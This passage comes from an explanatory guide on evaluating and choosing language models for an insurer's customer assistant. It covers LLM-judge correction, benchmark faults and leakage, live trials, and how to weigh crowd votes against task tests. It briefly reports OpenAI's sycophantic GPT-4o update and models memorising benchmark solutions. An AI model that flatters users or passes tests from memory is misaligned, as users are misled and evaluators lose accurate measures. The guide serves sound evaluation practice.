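Each model should also answer every question several times, because its answers vary. In Miller's example, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce the variance in that example by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test, so repeats can't replace additional questions. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to make the results steadier, since this tests a different system. NIST's AI 800-3 uses a statistical model to separate the sources of variation, such as how difficult each question is.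 This method often gave a more precise measure of uncertainty when tried on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

Repeats also show how consistent a model is. As Anthropic points out, a model that passes each question 75% of the time will pass only 42% of them three times running. A model that always passes half the questions and passes the rest half the time also averages 75%, but it will pass 56% of them three times running. The second model is more consistent, so it is better for two neighbours with identical policies, who should get the same answer. The insurer should keep the results for each question, because the average pass rate can't distinguish the two models.

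Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and they should see the answers in random order. Anthropic recommends using ordinary code for grading wherever possible. Code can check the cost, the response time and whether the assistant passed an injured customer to a person. Checking whether an answer agrees with the policy takes more judgment. If two models answer 620 questions three times each, claims staff would need 310 hours to grade the 3,720 answers at five minutes each. An LLM judge could grade them much faster, but it also makes mistakes.

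### Correcting an LLM judge

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a model's answers. Claims staff grade a sample of the same answers and find that the judge accepts 95% of the good ones but also 30% of the bad ones. If θ is the true pass rate, then

0.90 = 0.95 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

and so

θ = (0.90 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.92

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, to AI tests. Of 1,000 answers, about 923 are good. The judge passes 877 of those and 23 of the 77 bad ones, for a total of 900. Its score is too low because it rejects 46 good answers and accepts only 23 bad ones. If only 70% of a weaker model's answers were good, the same judge would pass 75.5%, so the score would be too high.

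The judge therefore makes models look more alike than they are. With these error rates, a true gap of 5 points between two models appears as 3.25. The correction restores the average but doesn't identify the 23 bad answers that the judge missed, some of which might be false promises of cover.

Prediction-powered inference is a more general method, introduced in 2023 and now increasingly common in AI evaluation, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). It doesn't need the judge's error rates. It measures how far the judge's average is from the staff's on a random sample that both have graded, and subtracts the difference:

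corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all the other answers − (judge's pass rate on the sample − staff's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge passes 181 (90.5%) and the claims staff pass 185 (92.5%). The judge's pass rate on those 200 is 2 points lower than the staff's, so the corrected rate is 90 + 2, or 92%. The same calculation works for marks out of ten. A refined version gives the judge's grades less weight when they predict the staff's grades poorly.

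*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction based on error rates. Its formulas give the following margins for this example.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Staff's 200 grades alone | 3.7 points |
| Correction from error rates | 5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9 points |
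| The same, with the judge's weight tuned | 3.1 points |

The judge adds little here. Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the staff's grades alone, and the best one improves precision only as much as about 87 extra staff grades would. This is because most answers are good, so the staff's grades vary little, while the judge's mistakes add noise. However, Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction stays accurate when the staff's sample has a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, provided the judge's error rates don't change. The insurer could therefore deliberately include more bad answers in the sample.

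As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and people's is above 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in this example scores 0.33, which is consistent with its modest contribution. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human grades.

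Arawjo also warns researchers never to run significance tests on an LLM judge's uncorrected scores, however well the judge agrees with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". LLM judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, and in a large test, a small bias of this kind can look like a real difference between models.

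The judge may also be more lenient towards one model than another. Suppose that model A gives good answers 85% of the time and model B 88%, but A's bad answers are more fluent, so the judge accepts 50% of them and only 30% of B's. The judge will then pass 88.3% of A's answers and 87.2% of B's. If the insurer corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on B, A's apparent lead widens to 90% against 88%, even though B gives good answers more often.

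This happens with real data too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used LLM judges to compare two models on biology questions. One judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with the other model's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The insurer should therefore have its staff grade a random sample of answers from each model. It should also measure the judge's accuracy on answers from its own use case rather than rely on published figures, because a judge's accuracy varies with the task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons.

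### When the test is wrong

A carefully built test can still have serious flaws, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In each of its 500 problems, a model must fix a bug in real software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published it in 2024, after three experienced engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. To pass one problem's tests, for example, a solution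 had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than about 84%, so the best score was already close to that limit. The audit covered problems that a model had failed, so it was also unlikely to find tests that let wrong solutions through.

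The problems and their solutions had also leaked into training data, since both came from public software projects that AI developers train on. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered a detail from the software's later release notes. The scores therefore partly reflected memory, to an unknown extent.

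OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). In a second audit, AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, and a separate team of engineers found faults in 34%. This time the engineers also looked for tests that were too lenient, and named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

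The insurer's test would be smaller and easier to check, but it could have the same faults. Claims staff should review every question that both models fail repeatedly, because the reference answer may be wrong. They should also review a random sample of passes. Leaks are less likely with private records, though the insurer should make sure its suppliers don't train on the questions it sends them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

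Test cases also go out of date. When the insurer changes its policy wording, some reference answers become wrong, and new products bring new questions. The insurer can replace part of the test every few months and keep the rest so that it can compare new results with old ones. A test that every model passes doesn't help in choosing between them, although it can still show when an update has broken something.

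The insurer can also overestimate the assistant's pass rate if it tunes the assistant on the test questions. Suppose its engineers try 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 100 questions. All 20 are equally good, and any two of them get different results on 10% of the questions. By luck alone, the highest-scoring version will score about 4 points above its true pass rate. The engineers should develop the instructions on one set of questions and keep a second set for the final comparison. If they use an LLM judge, they should likewise use one set of staff grades to improve its instructions and another to measure its errors.

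### The live trial

A test also misses whatever its criterion leaves out. Anthropic describes a task from τ2-bench, a customer-service test, in which a model had to book a flight. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in Anthropic's view, a better solution for the customer, but the test marked it as a failure. Conversely, an answer could pass the insurer's criterion because it matches the policy, even if policyholders find it too confusing to use.

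A limited live trial can reveal such problems. The insurer would offer the assistant to a small share of policyholders and randomly assign each one to a model that passed the earlier test. For each model, it could compare how many people still phone the call centre, repeat a question or have to correct a claim. Assigning people rather than individual messages prevents anyone from switching models in the middle of a problem.

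The trial needs many more people than the test needed questions, because each policyholder sees only one model. The insurer would need about 3,200 policyholders for each model to detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share who phone anyway, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before. It should decide in advance what would stop the trial, such as a single confirmed false promise of cover. Complaints may reveal such a promise months too late, so claims staff need to keep grading a random sample of live answers.

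## How should crowd preference and task results be weighed?

After its test, the insurer may find that the crowd prefers model A but model B gives more answers that match the policy. People who advise on choosing models disagree about how much the crowd's preference should count.

### Four positions

Arena relies most heavily on votes. It made a fast version of Max, its router trained on votes, the default in its ordinary chat mode. LMArena has also called it "a positive thing" when testing helps developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) describes the company's evaluations as the de facto standard. Midha was writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that had just invested in the company. Trusting the votes makes sense for Arena's own chat service because its users are the voters.

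Others use the ranking only as a filter. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of chief information officers in 15 industries, found that companies increasingly use outside rankings such as LMArena's to narrow the field before running their own trials. This survey also comes from a16z, which published it two weeks after announcing its investment in LMArena. But the finding that buyers treat the ranking as "just one factor" does little to promote that investment, so a16z probably reported it honestly. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which uses medicine as its example, recommends that buyers not choose a model from leaderboards alone, but also read what the developer says about its limitations and intended uses.

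*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for researchers in public administration, advises against using a leaderboard to justify selecting or dismissing a model, and recommends a small test instead. Taken literally, that rules out even using a leaderboard to narrow the list of candidates, but testing all 427 models on Arena's text list is impractical. The guide's main objection is that models have trained on the test questions, which is less of a problem when voters write new prompts.

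A third position is to average crowd preference with other measures. Arena does this in its optional ranking that gives factuality a 25% weight.

The fourth is to ignore the crowd. Surge AI, which sells expert evaluations, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One voter had preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch pan, which is nearly twice as large. The 52% is higher than the 50% expected if two people chose between A and B at random, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that LMSYS's graduate students agreed with the crowd on most battles. Surge may have looked at harder cases or counted ties differently. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that these rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences.

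*Giving your AI a Job Interview*, from One Useful Thing, a newsletter on using AI, makes a more practical case for private tests. Its author asked several models to score a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, out of ten, and repeated the question ten times with each model. Each model's scores were fairly consistent, but scores varied widely between models. That difference would matter to a company that wants cautious advice, and no general ranking includes it. The author recommends that organisations test models on their own work, run each task several times and have experts grade the results.

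### How organisations actually choose

Many teams test models privately, though much of this testing is informal. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed AI agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Teams generally tried the most powerful models they could get and picked one based on how it performed in their own application. But 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. That approach would be risky for the insurer. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of mistakes only through later consequences such as financial losses.

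Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. A low score could prevent a model's deployment, but a high score didn't guarantee it, and product teams often built internal tests. The interviews covered benchmarks in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how buyers treat crowd votes.

There is little evidence on crowd votes specifically. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because they found votes easier to interpret. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that everyone distrusted the rankings yet used them as "weak priors" to narrow the search. By the paper's own count, however, only three of the eight described using leaderboards as a filter, and five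 had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview. Seven mainly followed recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Amsterdam city employees about choosing models. Even technical staff struggled to connect a benchmark score to their own use. Some also said that seeing raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model and overlook others that might do the job equally well. This is a good reason to convert a model's lead in crowd preference into an expected difference on the task before comparing it with anything else.

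These four studies describe what people do. They don't compare how well the chosen models later performed, so they can't show which position is right.

### When the crowd deserves weight

Crowd preference deserves a lot of weight when voters judge roughly the qualities that matter in the deployment, or when the deployer has no good way to measure those qualities. General chat for a similar public meets the first condition, as do writing and images that people judge by taste. A company that sells birthday cards has no answer key for verses, and it may learn more from thousands of strangers' preferences than from the opinions of three colleagues.

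The second condition often applies when an organisation can't foresee how people will use a model. If an employer gives a chat assistant to 5,000 staff, a test built from 200 guessed tasks may miss most of what they ask. The crowd's prompts over-represent some kinds of request, but they cover a much wider range. The employer could start with the crowd's ranking, then build a test once it has collected real questions from staff.

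Someone with no budget for testing should also use the crowd's ranking, since a weak guide is better than none. According to One Useful Thing, informal impressions are good enough for individuals. An individual can combine them with the crowd's ranking in an afternoon.

Crowd preference deserves little weight when answers can be checked. A firm that extracts dates from contracts can have software grade 1,000 cases overnight, and votes add little to a test that precise. The same is true when the users are experts who notice errors that voters miss, or when the work takes many steps and the votes come from short chats. The case for discounting votes is clearest when errors are rare but serious. If a model makes one false promise in every 200 answers, almost none of its voters will see one. Most of these conditions apply to the insurer's assistant.

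### Limits before averages

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That is fine for tone and clarity, but the insurer doesn't want a pleasant style to make up for false promises of cover. The insurer should therefore remove any model that breaks its limits on cost, speed or risk before combining results.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows what can happen when good results from users outweigh testers' doubts. Before the update, according to OpenAI, the company used its evaluations of problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, so the testers' doubts did not stop the release.

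Amsterdam's results give another reason not to average scores. Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that high factuality (giving correct answers) did not imply high honesty (admitting when they didn't know). The city's advisers had said they could accept a model failing to answer if it was honest about its limits. An average of the two scores could have concealed low honesty in a model with high factuality. Amsterdam instead publishes a table with separate columns for factuality, honesty, bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data.

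Rules or costs can prevent a company from using a model, however highly it ranks. Pan and colleagues found that a few teams used open models because they weren't allowed to send sensitive data to a supplier, or because their volume of work made other models too expensive.

If a manager says that a large enough gain would justify a few more false promises, then the criterion should give false promises a specific weight instead of treating the rule against them as a limit. A crowd score shouldn't help a model pass a limit, because votes for its answers, unlike clean test cases, aren't evidence that it rarely makes false promises.

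### Combining the two results

Suppose A and B both pass the limits. The insurer can treat the crowd score as a prior, a prediction made before seeing the test results, and the test results as new data. To combine them, it needs both in the same units, here percentage points of the pass rate. This example counts every case equally for simplicity, and all its numbers are invented.

A leads B by 60 points on Arena's leaderboard. Among models the insurer tested in the past, each 30-point lead on the leaderboard corresponded to a one-point lead on the insurer's test, so A is predicted to score 2 points higher than B. The error in such predictions has a standard deviation of 5 points. The insurer then tests both models on about 220 cases, and B scores 6 points higher, with a standard error of 3.

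The rule gives each result a weight of one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

combined estimate = (prediction × 1/5² + test result × 1/3²) / (1/5² + 1/3²)

Counting a lead for A as positive and a lead for B as negative, this is

(2 × 0.040 − 6 × 0.111) / 0.151 = −3.9

so the best estimate is that B is better by 3.9 points. The test gets 74% of the weight and the crowd 26%. The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 1/√0.151, or 2.6 points. Zero is 1.5 standard deviations away from −3.9, which leaves about a 7% chance that A is really the better model.

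The standard deviation of 5 has two parts:

variance of the prediction = transfer error² + (standard error of the crowd's gap / 30)²

Transfer error is the typical difference between a model's real advantage on the task and the advantage its crowd score predicts. If the 60-point gap has a standard error of 6 points, uncertainty from the votes contributes (6/30)², or 0.04, to a total variance of 25. Unlimited further votes would remove that 0.04 and reduce the standard deviation from 5 to 4.996. The estimate would still favour B by 3.9 points, because extra votes measure the crowd's preference more precisely but don't bring it closer to the insurer's criterion.

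Reweighting the votes to match the insurer's questions should reduce the transfer error, but it leaves far fewer effective votes. The second part of the formula may then be large enough that collecting more votes would help.

The 220-case test would have a standard error of 5 if it had only about 80 cases. In this example, the crowd score therefore carries as much weight as about 80 test cases, however many millions of votes it is based on. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives public data less weight. Its method predicts a system's success rate on a new benchmark from public results, then updates the prediction as test results arrive. The method fits its prior to millions of public responses but gives it the weight of only two observed results. If the prediction from public data is 80% and the system then passes 5 of 8 cases, the new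 estimate is (2 × 0.8 + 5) / (2 + 8), or 66%.

The insurer's rule assumes that the two errors are unrelated. They are related if an LLM judge grades the test and gives higher grades to the same long, confident answers that voters prefer. Agreement between the crowd and the judge would then be closer to one piece of evidence than two. Having staff grade the test reduces this risk.

The test can also differ from live use. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as expected from their accuracy on expert-labelled data. If the insurer thinks its test typically misses live performance by 2 points, it should add 2² to the test's variance, raising it from 9 to 13. B's estimated lead then falls to 3.3 points, and the chance that A is better rises to 13%.

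### Estimating transfer error

The 5 is the hardest number to find, and nobody publishes it for insurance questions. The insurer can estimate it from past models:

1. Choose a dozen models with published crowd scores, as similar as possible to the current candidates.
2. Run them all on the same test questions and grade their answers in the same way.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the pass rate from the crowd score, and calculate the variance of the results around the line.
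4. Subtract the part of that variance that comes from the test's own noise.
5. Double what is left, because a comparison involves the errors of two models, and take the square root.

Suppose the variance around the line is 17. A gap between two models on this test has a noise variance of 3², or 9, so each model contributes 4.5. Subtracting 4.5 from 17 leaves 12.5 for each model's transfer error. Doubling that gives a variance of 25 for the gap between two models, or a standard deviation of 5. Without the subtraction, the insurer would count some of the test's noise as transfer error and trust the crowd too little.

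Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, solved a similar problem at Google. They wanted quick measurements that could stand in for a slow, long-term outcome when testing changes to a recommendation system. They used 307 past experiments to estimate how the true effects on both were related, after removing the noise. Their measure of a stand-in's quality is

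quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / true variance)

If the crowd's true preferences have a correlation of 0.4 with the task results, and the variance from noise in the votes is a tenth of the variance in true preferences, the measured preferences have a correlation of 0.38 with the task results. Collecting more votes could raise this to at most 0.4.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that the best stand-in depends on the size of the experiment. In a small experiment, it is better to use a steady measurement, even if it is somewhat off target, but closeness to the real goal matters more as the experiment grows. The insurer should therefore rely on crowd preference when it has 30 test cases and hardly at all when it has 2,000. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) faced the same trade-off at Google and, in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, report stand-ins that were eight times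 as sensitive as the long-term measure and consistently moved in the same direction. Arena's scores are sensitive, but the insurer has to find out whether they move in the same direction as its own results.

The insurer has only a dozen models, compared with Google's hundreds of experiments, so the true figure behind an estimate of 5 could be anywhere from about 3 to 10. The insurer should therefore check whether its decision depends on the exact value.

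| Standard deviation of the crowd's prediction | Weight on the crowd | Combined estimate | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 50% | B by 2.0 | 17% |
| 5 points | 26% | B by 3.9 | 7% |
| 10 points | 8% | B by 5.3 | 3% |
| Crowd ignored | 0% | B by 6.0 | 2% |

The insurer should choose B in every row, whether it uses crowd preference as one input or ignores it. The difference between those two approaches would matter if the test had put B ahead by only a point or so.

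Grading 220 answers from each of a dozen models would take staff about 220 hours, at five minutes an answer. That could be worthwhile for a company that expects to choose models several times a year. A cheaper approach uses a public benchmark that resembles the task. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from the ones it has, using only averages and correlations, which researchers can estimate even when many scores are missing. With the crowd score as the single predictor, its approach implies

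error for one model = √(1 − r²) × standard deviation of task results

where r is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 3.8 points give an error of 3.5 for one model, or 5 for a comparison of two. Both inputs should come from models near the candidates' level, to avoid an inflated correlation.

Past models can be a poor guide for other reasons too. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that old and new experiments come from the same population, which they call a strong assumption. It is even stronger for AI models, which change a lot in a year. Developers also differ in how closely they fit their models to Arena's measures, a concern Cohere raises about private testing. If A's developer chose it from 27 variants by their Arena votes, its lead is probably weaker evidence about insurance questions than the same lead would be for a model nobody had tuned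 for Arena. The insurer could then lower its 2-point prediction, increase the 5, or both.

### When another test is worth its cost

More testing is useful only if it might change the choice. To put a value on that, suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and each bad answer costs £10 in staff time. The average loss from choosing now, in points of the pass rate, is

average loss = σ × (φ(z) − z × Q(z))

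where σ is the standard deviation of the current estimate and z is the leading model's lead divided by σ. The standard bell curve has height φ(z) at z, and Q(z) is the area under it beyond z. The formula multiplies each amount by which the other model might be better by the chance of that happening. It gives the most that perfect information could be worth.

A real test is worth less than a noiseless one. Its value comes from the same formula, with σ replaced by V/√(V + 9), where V is the variance of the current estimate and 9 is the variance of the new test's noise.

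| What the insurer knows | Better choice | Good answers lost a year, on average, by choosing now | Good answers a 220-case test would recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crowd score only | A, by 2 points | 1,150 | 890 |
| The crowd score and one test | B, by 3.9 points | 74 | 6 |

Before any testing, A had a 66% chance of being the better model, and a test was worth about £8,900 a year. Grading 440 answers takes about 37 hours, or £1,500 at £40 an hour, so the test was worth far more than it cost. A second test of the same size would cost the same but be worth only about £60, so the insurer should stop comparing pass rates and choose B.

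It may still need more cases to check its limits. Even if B made none on the 200 questions the policy doesn't settle, its true rate of false promises could be nearly 2%. A false promise can cost thousands of pounds, so that uncertainty matters much more than the remaining doubt about which model has the higher pass rate.

Another public benchmark would probably add little new information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined 133 benchmarks and found that a few scores could predict many of the others. If an insurer added five similar benchmark scores to its average as though they were independent, it would count much of the same evidence five times.

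Switching also costs money. Buyers told Wang and colleagues that changing models had become harder as they built up long instructions tuned to one supplier's model. Pan and colleagues found teams running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their systems. If the insurer already uses A and each bad answer costs £10, B's 3.9-point advantage is worth about £39,000 a year. A £10,000 switch would pay for itself within a few months, but a £100,000 switch probably wouldn't before better models appear.

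Money is sometimes better spent on improving the rest of the system than on switching models. Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in judged scores on Arena prompts. The other 91% was variation among answers from the same model. Much of that variation is presumably because some questions are harder than others, which the insurer can't change. But better document search or clearer instructions might fix more bad answers than switching from model A to model B.

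### Tracing a disagreement

The crowd's prediction and the test result are 8 points apart, which may be due to chance. The difference has a standard deviation of √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, so a gap of 8 or more should occur about one time in six. A gap of more than 12 would be a reason to investigate before averaging, because either the test has a fault or the insurer has underestimated the transfer error. The insurer should start by checking that the model it tested has the same version and settings as the one on the list.

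The insurer can then move from the crowd's vote to its own measure of fitness by changing one thing at a time. The table gives each result as A's share of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. A 6-point lead for B in the pass rate becomes a 47% share for A.

| Who judges, and how | A's share | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's voters, on an even mix of coding and documents | 58.5% | – |
| Arena's voters, reweighted to the insurer's mix | 51.8% | Prompts |
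| Policyholders choosing the answer they prefer, on the insurer's questions | 53% | People, and the exact questions |
| Claims staff grading the same answers against the policy | 47% | Criterion |
| The same grades, with serious mistakes counting more | 45% | Averaging |

In this invented case, most of the disagreement comes from the prompts and the criterion. The apparent effect of changing the voters is too small to interpret because it is well within the margin of error for 400 policyholders' votes. The size of each effect also depends somewhat on the order of the steps, so reweighting last, for instance, could make the prompts' share larger or smaller.

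Each cause needs a different response. If the prompts explain the gap, the insurer can use a ranking for its own kind of question and expect a smaller transfer error. If the raters explain it, the insurer should ask its own customers and give less weight to strangers' preferences. If the averaging explains it, the insurer should check that the costs assigned to serious mistakes are realistic, because the result now depends on them.

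A gap that comes from the criterion is harder to resolve. If policyholders prefer A's answers because they sound confident, even when they are wrong, the insurer should rely on its staff's grades. But policyholders may prefer A because B's correct answers are hard to follow. In that case the criterion omits clarity, and the insurer should either start grading for it or instruct B to write more plainly, then test again. Reading the 20 or 30 answers where policyholders and staff disagree most should show which explanation is right.

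People within one organisation can also disagree about how to judge a model. Amsterdam asked an expert board and 429 users of its internal chatbot what mattered most in a model. Six of the seven board members who replied gave inclusion the highest possible rating. The users put quality and factuality well ahead of everything else, with inclusion and sustainability much lower. Samson and colleagues suggest that users may be less aware of the wider risks, but they didn't investigate this, and users may have been thinking about their immediate tasks. More votes or test cases won't settle such a disagreement, so someone with authority has to choose what the model is for.
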